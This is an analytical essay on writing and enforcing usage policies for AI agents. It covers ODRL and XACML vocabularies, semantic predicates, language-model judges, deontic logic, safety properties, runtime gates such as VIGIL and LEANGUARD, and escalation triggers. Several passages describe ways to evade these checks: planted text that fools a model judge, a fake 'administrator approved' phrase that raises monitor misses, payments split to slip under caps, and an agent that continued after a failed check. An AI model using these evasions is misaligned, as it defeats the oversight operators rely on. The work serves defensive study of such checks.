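The W3C group is also writing a vocabulary for AI uses of content, and W3C (2026) announced the first draft on 27 May. W3C's *ODRL Profile AI Vocabulary* is labelled as very early and incomplete. It defines data mining and indexing, but not AI training, which its example permits, or AI augmentation, which its example forbids. Minutes from W3C (2026) show that on 1 June the group was still discussing whether "data mining" was the best top-level term, since people in the industry see it as dated. Several other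 organisations have published vocabularies for the same purpose, which overlap and don't work together. Even a finished version would cover what AI systems may do with content, not what a shopping assistant should count as a hidden fee.

### Terms to look up, local facts and judgements

Vaughan (2026) takes a more favourable view of ODRL in *Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression*, an Internet-Draft written by an individual rather than an IETF group. Vaughan calls a policy interpretable if its terms have shared definitions that software can identify, and actionable if an agent can get a definite answer from it without asking a person. A field called `may_train` isn't interpretable, because each reader has to guess what it means. ODRL does best on both properties among the formats Vaughan surveys. But the survey includes robots.txt, a file that only lists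 which parts of a website crawlers may visit, so the comparison favours ODRL. Two careful programmers could also implement `spatial` differently, even though it has a published definition.

How much trouble a term causes depends largely on how hard it is to check whether it applies. Software can look up amounts and times, but someone first has to make a few choices, such as whether the amount includes delivery. W3C strongly recommends stating a time zone, because midnight on 31 December comes hours earlier in Tokyo than in Lisbon. Once those choices are made, any remaining errors are ordinary bugs or bad data.

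Other terms depend on local facts. An operator might instruct a coding agent to run "the test suite" before it submits a change. In one project that is a single command, while another has quick tests, slow tests and some that are no longer run. The people who work on a project know what the phrase means there, but no general vocabulary could define it. Someone has to record which command it refers to and update the record when the command changes. The same is true of "the shop down the road". Software can then treat the local fact like an amount or a time, but it will misapply the rule if the record is wrong.

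A semantic predicate is a condition whose truth depends on meaning, such as "private", "harmful" or "hidden fee". Its truth generally can't be looked up in a record, so a person or a program has to judge each case and may get it wrong. Vaughan's example is a policy that requires use to be "fair". An agent can't get a definite answer from it because software can't check fairness.

Some semantic predicates look like simple comparisons. ODRL has a left operand called `purpose`, for which W3C gives the example "Educational use". Software can easily compare the purpose in a request with the purpose in the policy. But under W3C's draft, the request may include the purpose, so the engine may only be checking what the requester wrote. An agent that labels its request "educational" would then pass, whatever it later did with the material.

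### No vehicles in the park

A careful definition may not be enough to turn "private" into something that software can look up. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to think so in 1958, when he imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Words like "vehicle" have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this their open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

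Hart argued that even careful rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles from the park had chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers. They never thought of a child's electric toy car, so they hadn't decided whether to give up some quiet to allow it, and a longer definition of "vehicle" couldn't have recorded that decision.

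The household's operator would be in the same position if she told her assistant never to send private data to anyone outside the family. Medical records and bank PINs are clearly private. But the assistant has to give the shop a delivery address, and a cake order may need a child's name and age. A furniture seller might offer to match a sofa to a photo of the living room. She has probably never considered whether such a photo is private, and her answer might depend on the seller.

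Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in the same year, doubted that a word's meaning settles even the clear cases. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, but whether the rule covers this one seems to depend on what the rule is for. Similarly, a password is clearly a credential, but an assistant that may never share credentials with anyone can't log in to the shop.

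People who work in a narrow domain can stipulate what a word means instead of relying on its everyday meaning. A bank might define a new payee as an account that the customer hasn't paid in the past twelve months, so its staff would no longer have to discuss what "new" means. A W3C group that set out to write an ODRL profile for market-data licences kept the task manageable by excluding licences for "Alt Data" (alternative data). Vaughan makes a similar point about a protocol for text and data mining, which records only whether the rights holder has reserved mining, so software can always get a yes-or-no answer.

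This reply works in some cases, and Hart allowed for it. He wrote that rule-makers could provide for every case in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and they knew them all. A payments database with a dozen fields comes close to meeting that condition, but the emails and web pages an agent reads do not. Hart also pointed out that if rule-makers fix a word's meaning anyway, they decide future cases blindly, including some they would have wanted to decide differently. If the household defines private data as card numbers, passwords and medical record numbers, software can search for all three. But the message "Dad's results weren't good" contains none of them, so the software would not stop the agent from sending it.

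Stipulating a definition therefore does little harm when the operator cares about the defined thing itself, such as a sum of money, and more when the definition only stands in for what the operator cares about. Termont and colleagues also object that specialised vocabularies lead to evaluators that can't work with one another's policies. That matters a lot to companies that exchange data, but less to an operator who writes rules for one agent.

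### A language model as the judge

An operator who doesn't want to stipulate a meaning can ask a language model to judge each case. The household's rule might be:

`deny if action = send_message and contains_private_data(message)`

Before a message goes out, the engine uses a model to check whether the text contains private data. The model returns true or false, and the engine applies the rule. The rule is as exact as before, because the engine denies the message whenever it receives "true", but its input is now the model's judgment.

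Suppose the model takes "Dad's results weren't good" to be about a pub quiz and returns "false". The engine correctly lets the message through, and the log records the condition as false. If an auditor later replays the log against the card, as Mavračić proposes, the replay uses the same wrong input and finds no violation. The auditor would have to read the message to discover the mistake.

The card may not show that a judgement is involved. If the model returns a score and the condition is `privacy_risk > 0.8`, the condition looks just like a spending limit, even though the score being compared with the exact threshold is an estimate. The same is true of the bank's condition that a payment's risk score must be below 0.70.

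If the model returns no result, perhaps because the service is down, the household's prohibition may fail in the same way as the bank's rule about mule accounts, and the message may go out. A rule that permits only messages the model has classified as free of private data would block the message.

Using a model as the judge also weakens one of the main advantages of a policy engine, that persuasive text doesn't affect its decisions. The judge has to read the message, so anyone who can influence the message can try to influence the judge. A web page with planted instructions might get the agent to add a line to the message saying that the family has already published everything in it. Vaughan warns of a similar attack on agents that use language models to read terms of service, in which carefully written terms could lead the model to a more permissive reading than the document supports. Vaughan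 concludes that agents must not base usage decisions on such readings.

That is sensible advice for a web crawler, which can stay away from a site whose terms it can't interpret. But the household may have no other way to check messages for private data, so its alternative might be to have no rule at all. The household could let the model's answer block messages but never permit one that another rule forbids. If the model were fooled, it would then let through only messages the other rules already allowed, though if it were overcautious, it could still block harmless ones.

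A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about medical records, where there is a right answer. But the operator hasn't decided whether the photo of the living room is private, so the model in effect decides for her. If the supplier replaces the model, the decision may change even though nobody has edited the card.

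## Obligations and rules about sequences of actions

Each rule so far determines whether one proposed action may go ahead. An operator may also want to require an action, such as emailing a receipt after every purchase, or to limit what an agent does over a whole day. A single request doesn't contain enough information to enforce either. The agent may never propose the action it is supposed to take, and a daily total depends on requests that the engine has already answered.

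### Obligations that come with a decision

In XACML, an obligation is an instruction that the policy engine returns with a permit or deny decision. The policy writer specifies which decision it accompanies. In one of OASIS's examples, a physician may write to a patient's medical record provided that an email is sent to the patient. The enforcement point, which is the software that holds the request, must refuse access if it doesn't understand the obligation or can't carry it out. XACML also has "advice", which looks similar, but the enforcement point may ignore it.

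This works well for the household's receipts. When the shopping assistant asks to buy a kettle, the engine returns a permit with an obligation to email a receipt, and the payment software sends it, so the assistant doesn't have to remember to. But an XACML obligation can only arise from a request. "Pay the electricity bill by the 28th" can't be written as an XACML obligation, because if the assistant never tries to pay the bill, the engine makes no decision to attach it to.

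On Mavračić's policy card, obligations are actions that must always occur under specified conditions. The bank's payments agent must tell users about fees and limits, record their consent, follow the escalation protocol and maintain an audit trail. Mavračić also suggests that, before each action, the agent should confirm that it can supply the evidence its obligations require. This check works for consent, which must exist before the payment, but for anything the agent must do afterwards, it shows only that the agent could comply.

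The clinical assistant's card sets a target for one such later step. Over 30 days, the median time for a clinician to take over and review a case should be 15 minutes. A patient can wait six hours without breaching this target if most others wait less than 15 minutes.

### Duties, consequences and remedies in ODRL

ODRL uses the term "duty" for four different things. According to W3C's draft on how evaluators should behave, a duty can be a condition of a permission, a standalone obligation, a consequence of not fulfilling an obligation, or a remedy for breaking a prohibition.

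In the draft's example of a condition, someone called Billie may play a song after a payment of 5 euros to Sony. The evaluator permits the request if the record of past events contains such a payment, for example from two days earlier, and denies it otherwise. In a variant, the condition applies only on Sundays, so Billie can play the song free on a Tuesday.

The evaluator checks only for a matching payment. The payment can come from someone else, since a company might pay for its employees. Nothing links the payment to this particular rule, though W3C suggests such a link as a useful extension. As the draft stands, one payment appears to cover any number of plays, and 5 euros that Billie paid Sony for a different song would also count.

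In the draft's example of an obligation, one party must pay another 500 euros. If the payment takes place, the obligation is "fulfilled". If it doesn't, the result is "not-set" rather than "violated". The obligation has no deadline, so the payment is never late.

Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, in *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)*, propose that a duty is fulfilled when a single action of the right type covers exactly the assets that the duty names. Suppose the household tells its assistant to delete ten old invoices and the assistant deletes them one at a time. Under this definition it hasn't fulfilled the duty, because no single deletion covers all ten. Bonatti and colleagues note that other definitions are possible. They also leave for later work any terms that depend on history, such as the number of times someone has used a file.

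Consequences and remedies are duties that apply after a rule is broken. If the assistant misses the due date for the electricity bill, a consequence might be to pay a late fee. W3C's information model adds the consequence to the original duty, so the household then owes both the bill and the fee. If the assistant discloses a customer's data when a rule prohibits it, a remedy might require the assistant to notify that customer. Logicians have worked on duties that arise from broken rules since 1963, because an obvious way of writing them down leads to a contradiction.

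### A duty that follows a breach

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to discuss the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes a contrary-to-duty obligation as one that specifies what ought to be the case if something wrong is true. In a version for the bank's agent, let *d* mean that the agent discloses a customer's data and *n* that it sends the customer a breach notice. O stands for "it ought to be that", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

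| Sentence | In standard deontic logic |
|---|---|
| The agent ought not to disclose the data. | O¬d |
| It ought to be that, if the agent doesn't disclose the data, it doesn't send a notice. | O(¬d → ¬n) |
| If the agent discloses the data, it ought to send a notice. | d → On |
| The agent discloses the data. | d |

These sentences seem consistent. The bank doesn't want leaks, doesn't want to alarm customers for no reason, and does want to tell them if a leak happens.

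Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, gives a different result. In it, O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq. The ban on disclosure and the ban on needless notices therefore imply O¬n, so the agent ought not to send a notice. But the agent has disclosed the data, so the remaining rule implies On, and the agent ought to send one. The logic also has an axiom that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so the four sentences produce a contradiction even though they could easily all be true.

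Dropping the axiom doesn't help much, because the conflicting duties remain, and in this family of logics a single conflict implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. The agent would also be obliged both to keep the data private and to send a notice saying that it didn't, a result philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

Rewriting the duty to notify as O(d → n) causes other problems. The duty becomes redundant because it already follows from the ban on disclosure, as does "it ought to be that, if the agent discloses the data, it deletes the logs". And when a disclosure happens, the rewritten duty no longer implies that the agent ought to send a notice.

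Most repairs change the logic. José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. The agent's ideal obligation is to keep the data private and send no notice, but once it has settled on disclosing the data, its actual obligation is to send one. The two obligations are of different kinds, so they don't contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action.

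Another approach attaches times to obligations. Before the leak, the agent ought not to disclose, and after it, the agent ought to notify. This suits software that keeps a log, but it doesn't help when both duties concern the same act. In a puzzle by James Forrester, one ought not to kill, but if one does, one ought to kill gently. A bank might similarly tell its agent not to email customer data, but to encrypt any it does email.

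Two recent proposals treat obligations as rules that can be set aside. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires any obligation derived from the rules to be consistent with the known facts. Once the agent has disclosed the data, the duty not to disclose it can no longer be derived, but the duty to notify can. The log would need to record the breach separately. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) represents obligations as constraints that other considerations may preempt.

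An ordinary policy engine doesn't derive new duties in this way, so it won't run into Chisholm's contradiction. But an operator can still write rules that conflict in much the same way. Suppose the bank denies all breach notices to avoid false alarms, but also requires a notice after a leak. If deny rules override all others, the engine blocks the notice when the customer needs it. The prohibition needs an exception for when the agent has disclosed something, and the engine can apply that exception only if it has a record of what has already happened.

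### Payments that pass one at a time

The bank's limit on payments shows more directly why the agent's earlier actions matter. Suppose the agent sends a known payee 2,000 pounds, the most the card allows at a time, once every 20 minutes or just over. If the other checks pass, each payment satisfies the rule, and the detector for more than three payments in an hour is not triggered. In a day, the agent makes about 70 payments, totalling about 140,000 pounds.

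The bank's risk score might rise as the payments mount up, but the three printed rules don't guarantee it. None of them uses the detector's count of recent payments, and Mavračić describes the detectors as running asynchronously, alongside the agent's work. A fourth payment within the hour could therefore go through, although the bank would have a record of it.

A lower limit per payment would only slow this down, and it would also block ordinary payments. What the bank needs is a running total, which the engine checks before each payment:

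sent today + this payment ≤ daily cap

With a cap of 5,000 pounds, the engine would refuse the third payment of 2,000. The condition is as easy to check as the original one, but the decision now depends on earlier payments as well as the current request.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have a precise account of which requirements on a sequence of actions a monitor can enforce. They treat a run as a sequence of actions that may go on forever, and a requirement as a set of acceptable runs.

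A requirement is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. The daily cap is a safety property because once the total exceeds 5,000 pounds, the run is unacceptable whatever the agent does next.

A requirement is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the requirement. For example, "the agent eventually pays the electricity bill" is a liveness property because the agent could still pay tomorrow, however long it has delayed. The requirement to pay 500 euros in W3C's example is also a liveness property, so the evaluator never reports a violation while the money remains unpaid.

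In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a bad step can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has information only about the steps taken so far. If the program can still satisfy a rule after any sequence of steps, halting it to enforce that rule is never justified.

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker (2005) studied more powerful monitors called edit automata, which can hold back actions and insert them later. For example, to enforce the requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, an edit automaton can keep a payment in a buffer until the program confirms it, and then release both. If no confirmation arrives, the payment is never released.

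### What a gate in front of an agent can enforce

An AI agent's tools may not allow this kind of buffering, because an action such as a bank transfer takes effect at once and can't be recalled. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out what a gate can enforce when it must decide before each such action whether to allow it, block it or substitute another.

Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies:

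- Never email private data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list.
- Never let the total transferred to any recipient in a day exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, send nothing further.

The gate needs different information to check each policy. For revocation, it only has to store whether the user has revoked access. For the cap, it needs a counter for each recipient and day, with the date supplied by a trusted clock. For the policy on private data, it needs the approved list and a judgement about what the message contains.

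Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that it never lets through a sequence of actions that breaks the policy, whatever the agent proposes. The gate must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies with the policy. Without this second requirement, a useless gate that blocks every action would qualify.

By Theorem 1, such a gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether a finite history is still acceptable. The theorem applies to any policy that permits at least one run and assumes that questions such as "does this contain private data?" get correct answers.

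One direction of the proof is simple. The gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would turn it into a bad prefix. A run violates a safety property only if it contains a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. A compliant run contains no bad prefix, so the gate never blocks any of its actions.

For the other direction, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then some unacceptable run has no bad prefix, so each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of an acceptable run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of this unacceptable run one by one. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of an acceptable run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows the whole unacceptable run, so it isn't sound.

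Ray's counterexample is the requirement that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the agent may never confirm. Substituting another action doesn't help, because it would either change a compliant run or amount to the same payment. An edit automaton avoids this problem only because it can delay the payment.

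The bank could choose a requirement that is easier to enforce, such as a confirmation within the five actions after a payment. If the agent paid and then took four other actions, the gate would block everything except a confirmation. It still couldn't make the agent confirm, so an agent that stopped working after the payment would leave it unconfirmed. The bank could also block a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first, which would limit the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

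A deadline in clock time is harder to enforce. "Confirm within an hour" is a safety property, because an hour without a confirmation is a bad prefix. But a gate can only block actions, not the passage of time. Ray cites Basin and colleagues (2013), who separate events that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. If the hour runs out, other software has to send the confirmation or alert someone.

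The theorem also depends on its assumption that the answers are correct. If a fallible judge decides what counts as private data, the guarantee covers only the data the judge classified as private, which may differ from what is actually private.

Even an enforceable cap may not do quite what the operator wants. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can send the full amount just before midnight and again just after. Because the cap is per recipient, the agent can also pay ten recipients up to ten times the cap in total. Closing both gaps would require more counters.

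However, more counters make the rules harder to analyse. A useful basic check is whether a set of rules can ever forbid anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this in every case if the rules can increase, decrease and test for zero two counters. A program can always answer it if counters only go up and the rules compare each one only with fixed numbers, although this may still take a lot of computation. Daily caps and revocation both fit within those limits.

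### Rules with a memory

Two systems from 2026 let operators write rules about order and history. In Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, the rules apply to "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for an agent. VIGIL compares each proposed tool call with the record of earlier calls. Its rule language has six standard forms:

| Form | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
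| Absence | Something never happens | Never subscribe to a service |
| Precedence | One thing happens only after another | Pay an invoice only after checking it |
| Response | One thing is always followed by another | Confirm every payment |
| Bounded response | The follow-up comes within a set number of steps | Confirm within the next five steps |
| Resolution | The final version is in order, whatever happened to earlier ones | Check the spreadsheet after its last edit |
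| Until | After a trigger, something is forbidden until something else happens | After a failed identity check, make no payments until a new check passes |

A rule can also require two steps to use the same value. Without this, an agent could check one invoice and pay another. In Li and colleagues' main example, software for a self-driving car has to validate an estimate of the camera's motion before another program uses it. The agent validates its final output but not the estimate, so the run breaks the rule even though each call looks harmless and the final output passes its format check.

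Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a policy. It detected 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 compliant runs. AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that judge one proposed action at a time, detected 34 and 40 of the violations, respectively. The difference was much smaller on two other benchmarks, where a single action usually reveals the violation. Memory of earlier actions therefore seems to help a lot with rules that depend on those actions and only a little with other rules.

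VIGIL also found problems with skills that companies had already released. A skill from the software company Databricks required agents to stop if a command-line program was missing or too old. In one run, the version check did not give the required result, but the agent continued. A precedence rule catches this because it allows later commands only after a successful check.

VIGIL's rule language can't express the bank's daily cap because it can't add up payment amounts. An operator could write a limit of three payments by nesting conditions, in effect forbidding any payment preceded by three others, but this would limit only the number of payments. The language also measures time bounds in steps rather than hours.

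Ray's theorem also applies to the response form. VIGIL checks prohibitions and preconditions before a call goes ahead, but it checks an open obligation only when the run ends. It can then report that the agent never confirmed a payment, but the money has already been sent.

VIGIL also cannot detect the individual steps inside a script. In one run, a script called `secure_archive.py` created an archive without encryption and immediately deleted the original file, although the policy required a check between the two steps. VIGIL recorded only the call to the script and missed the violation.

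*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and uses conditions that refer only to the past. It has three operators. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that it happened at some earlier point, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. Each can be limited to a period of time, or to events that concern the same person, conversation or resource. For example, a rule might allow a shop's agent to change an order only if it has already read the status of that order, rather than of any order.

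Each condition is a small program that can examine several past events, so it can compute a running total. LEANGUARD also records an approved call before the tool runs and counts it towards any quota while the result is still unknown. Otherwise, if an agent proposed two payments at almost the same time, each might fit under a cap because the other had not yet gone through.

In LEANGUARD, a customer's confirmation applies to one exact action and only once, so an agent can't use one approval for two refunds. Under ODRL's draft, Billie's 5-euro payment could cover any number of plays. LEANGUARD also blocks a call if data that a rule needs is missing or malformed. This keeps a failed lookup from disabling a prohibition, which could happen with the bank's check for mule accounts.

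Sankar and colleagues ran five language models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. Without LEANGUARD, the models carried out at least 33 calls that changed something and broke the formal policy. Seventeen of these broke a rule about order or history, such as a requirement to look up a booking before cancelling it. With LEANGUARD, the models carried out no calls that broke the policy, but this is by design, because LEANGUARD only passes on calls that the policy allows. Its effect on task completion is more informative. The models completed 72.7 percent of tasks without LEANGUARD and 70.9 percent when it blocked calls with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. When it blocked calls without an explanation, they completed 68.9 percent, a statistically significant drop.

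LEANGUARD doesn't check what the agent says. In customer-service and travel tasks where an attacker wanted a harmful reply rather than a harmful tool call, attacks still succeeded 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.0 percent without it. Because its logical operators refer only to past events, a rule can make one action depend on another but can't require the agent to act. If the agent discloses a customer's data and then proposes nothing more, LEANGUARD has no tool call to check. A rule could forbid all other work until the agent has sent the breach notice, which would at least give the agent a reason to send it.

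### Requirements that compare different runs

Checking some requirements takes more than a full history of the agent's actions. Suppose the household wants a sofa, will pay at most 900 dollars, and tells its assistant not to reveal that limit to the seller. The assistant opens with an offer of 720 dollars. If it always opens at 80 percent of the maximum, a seller who knows this can work out the limit, although no message mentions it.

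The log of this run shows only an ordinary offer. To find the leak, someone has to compare that offer with the one the assistant would have made if the maximum had been 600. If the assistant would have offered 480 in that case, its offer depends on the secret maximum.

In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperties for requirements on sets of runs. Whether a run satisfies a safety or liveness property depends on that run alone, whereas a hyperproperty may depend on how several runs compare. Examples include keeping a secret from influencing what outsiders see, and equal treatment. If a bank wants to give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in ethnicity, the record of one application can't show whether it does.

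A gate can check only the current run, so it has to use a substitute. Ray's policy on private data is a crude substitute because it checks what a message contains, not what the message depends on. A check for the household's maximum would search for "900" and let "720" through, even if the agent had calculated 720 from that maximum.

Information-flow tracking comes closer by marking the maximum and everything computed from it as secret, then stopping marked data from reaching the seller. This replaces a comparison between runs with a safety property of one run, which a gate can enforce. The offer of 720 is marked, so the gate blocks it.

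The substitute is stricter than the original requirement in some cases and weaker in others. If the assistant adds 10 dollars to the maximum and then subtracts the maximum, the result is always 10 and reveals nothing, but it still carries the mark. If the seller asks for 950 and the assistant refuses because that is over the maximum, the refusal reveals something about the maximum, but a tracker that follows only calculations would miss this. Tracking decisions as well would catch it, but the assistant could then hardly negotiate at all.

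Language models make tracking harder because the model reads the maximum together with everything else, and software can't easily tell which words of its reply depend on it. A cautious tracker would have to mark everything the model writes afterwards as depending on the maximum. According to Sankar and colleagues, CaMeL, a 2025 system, reduces the problem by separating program control from untrusted data and limiting where information may go. Li and colleagues point out that such systems track what data may influence but not duties such as validating a file before using it.

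An operator can test directly for equal treatment. The bank could run the same application twice, changing only the applicant's ethnicity, and compare the answers. A language model may give different answers even to identical applications, so the bank would need to repeat the test many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

Mavračić proposes that policy cards include fairness thresholds. The card for the clinical assistant has a detector called BiasDrift, which responds to a value of 0.1 or more. The printed card doesn't include a method for calculating this value. If the value measures a difference between groups of patients, the detector needs many cases to find one, so it can report unequal treatment in those cases but can't prevent it.

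## Rules for when the agent must ask a person

An operator often knows which cases will be difficult without knowing what she will want done about them. With an escalation rule, she only has to describe those cases in the policy file. When the agent reaches one, it stops until a person who can look at that particular case decides what to do.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles email for the leader of a research group. The agent sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews every action, she loses the time she hoped to save by delegating, but if she only looks at overall patterns now and then, she may learn too late that a reply gave away something confidential. Baum and colleagues want her to decide in advance when the agent must hand over to her, and to revise those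 conditions after seeing how they worked.

### What sets off an escalation

On Mavračić's triage card, for the assistant that sorts patients by urgency, two rules forbid any diagnosis or prescription. The escalation rule sends the assistant's suggestion to a clinician if at least one of four conditions holds:

| Condition | Kind of trigger | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| There is a red flag | Known danger | Someone or something has recognised a warning sign |
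| Confidence is below 0.8 | Low confidence | The assistant's estimate of its own reliability |
| At least one vital sign is missing | Missing information | A list of the measurements to expect |
| The patient is 65 or over and has chest pain | Fixed threshold | The recorded age and symptoms |

The age condition is easy to check but crude. A 65-year-old with chest pain always goes to a clinician, while a 64-year-old with the same pain does so only if another condition holds.

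A confidence trigger adapts to the case, but it won't fire when the assistant is wrong but 95 percent sure. It also fits awkwardly with the card's target for escalation precision, the share of escalations that clinicians later judge warranted. The target is 0.9 over 30 days. Suppose the assistant is right in 70 percent of the cases where its confidence is 0.7. If clinicians count an escalation as warranted only when the suggestion was wrong, just 30 percent of those escalations will qualify. The target makes more sense if clinicians also count cases where the suggestion was right but asking was reasonable.

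The condition on vital signs makes a missing fact a reason to ask a person. On the bank's card, a missing fact could instead keep the mule-account prohibition from matching. But software can only count missing facts if someone has listed which facts to expect. If nobody listed blood sugar as an expected measurement, the assistant won't ask when it's missing.

Novelty is a trigger on the bank's card, which requires a person's approval for a payment of 1,000 pounds or more to a new payee. The bank's records show whether the payee is new, but a familiar payee can also do something new. None of the printed conditions directly covers the customer's landlord suddenly asking for twice the usual rent, although the risk score might detect it.

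Neither card has a trigger for actions that can't be undone. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, gives such actions special attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may edit files inside the project folder without a check, because users can review those edits through version control, which keeps a history of the files. Mass deletions do go through a check. Some commands are destructive only in certain situations. For example, `git reset --hard` discards changes that the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history, so it does no damage if there are none. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check now takes the state of the project into account for such commands.

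Escalation also requires someone to answer. The bank's card sets a target of handling 95 percent of escalations within an agreed time, but the printed rules don't specify what the agent should do if nobody replies. Waiting is usually safe for a payment, but it may not be for a patient with a red-flag symptom.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A trigger with broader conditions catches more violations but also interrupts more legitimate work. Theorem 2 in Ray describes the best possible trade-off between two error rates for a gate that allows or blocks an action. The gate has some information about each action, which Ray calls *I*. Its miss rate, β, is the probability that it allows an action that violates the policy, and its false-block rate is the probability that it blocks an action that complies.

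Ray defines roc_I(β) as the lowest false-block rate that any rule using *I* can achieve while missing at most a share β of violations. According to the theorem, a likelihood-ratio test reaches this rate. The test compares how common the evidence is among violations with how common it is among compliant actions. The underlying result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is standard in statistics.

Suppose a bank's gate knows only whether the payee is new and whether it is night, with these invented figures:

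| Evidence | Share of violations | Share of compliant payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, at night | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| New payee, by day | 35% | 8% | 4.4 |
| Known payee | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

The best rule blocks the rows in order of their ratio. If it blocks only payments to new payees at night, it stops 60 percent of violations and 2 percent of compliant payments. If it blocks all payments to new payees, it stops 95 percent of violations and 10 percent of compliant payments. Blocking a random share of the payments in the second row gives results in between.

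No other rule can catch 95 percent of violations with fewer false blocks. A rule with fewer false blocks would have to let through some payments to new payees. To make up for the violations it missed, it would have to block more payments to known payees, where it would stop far more compliant payments for each violation it caught.

Adding a wrapper, such as a second model that reviews the first one's decisions or a vote among several models, doesn't remove this limit if the wrapper has only the same evidence. The wrapper still chooses which of these payments to block, and the theorem covers every such choice. Better results require new information, such as whether a payment matches an order, which might let the gate separate the risky daytime payments from the safe ones.

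The same limit applies to deciding when to ask a person, because an escalation trigger also divides actions into two groups. Ray doesn't prove a separate theorem for this case. A false alarm takes up a person's time instead of blocking a legitimate payment. The person may also have information the gate lacks, such as that the customer is buying a house, so the two together can do better than the gate alone.

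Claude Code's check has two stages, and Anthropic measured the trade-off between false blocks and missed dangerous actions after each. The first stage decides quickly and errs on the side of blocking. It blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of a small set of 52 real dangerous ones. The second stage reviews whatever the first flagged, using the same material but with an instruction to reason carefully. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4 percent and misses rose to 17 percent.

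More information did reduce misses in another test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. When Anthropic gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The published comparison has no figure for false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

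However, when Anthropic let the check read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools, the check became worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best possible rule. Such a rule would ignore unhelpful text, but a language model may find it confusing or persuasive. When Ray added a short phrase suggesting that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of 11 models.

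Ray also tested gates on a small open model acting as an agent. In 949 runs without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. The stricter of two gates cut this to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. Blocking can also change what an agent does next, which Theorem 2 leaves out. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was running.

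### A thousand actions and ten violations

One target Ray suggests for a gate is to miss at most 5 percent of violations while blocking at most 10 percent of compliant actions. That sounds quite good. But suppose an operator uses a trigger with exactly those error rates, and her agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. On average:

- **True alarms:** 95% of 10 = 9.5
- **False alarms:** 10% of 990 = 99
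- **Precision:** 9.5 / (9.5 + 99) ≈ 9%

More than nine in ten requests are therefore false alarms. To reach the triage card's target of 0.9 while catching 95 percent of violations, the trigger could raise only about one false alarm in the whole set, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent.

The result depends heavily on how common violations are. The next table keeps the 95 percent catch rate throughout.

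| Violations per 1,000 actions | Precision with 10% false alarms | False-alarm rate needed for 0.9 precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 51% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 80% | 4.5% |

A target of 0.9 may be realistic for triage, if about three in ten patients need a clinician, but it would be very hard to meet for routine payments. Even if Anthropic's two-stage check had the same error rates on these 1,000 actions, 10 of them violations, it would raise about 4 false alarms and 8.3 true ones, a precision of 68 percent, and miss 1.7 violations.

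High precision isn't enough, because it doesn't count the cases that never reached a person. A triage assistant that escalated only patients who had already collapsed would easily reach 0.9. The card's other published target, for how quickly clinicians take over, doesn't count missed cases either. If staff adjust the trigger to meet the precision target, the easiest way may be to have the assistant ask less often. A hospital could check for missed cases by having clinicians review a random sample of those the assistant treated as routine.

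### What reviewers do with the requests

The calculation so far assumes that the person asked will decide correctly. Claude Code provides evidence on this because, by default, it used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97 percent.

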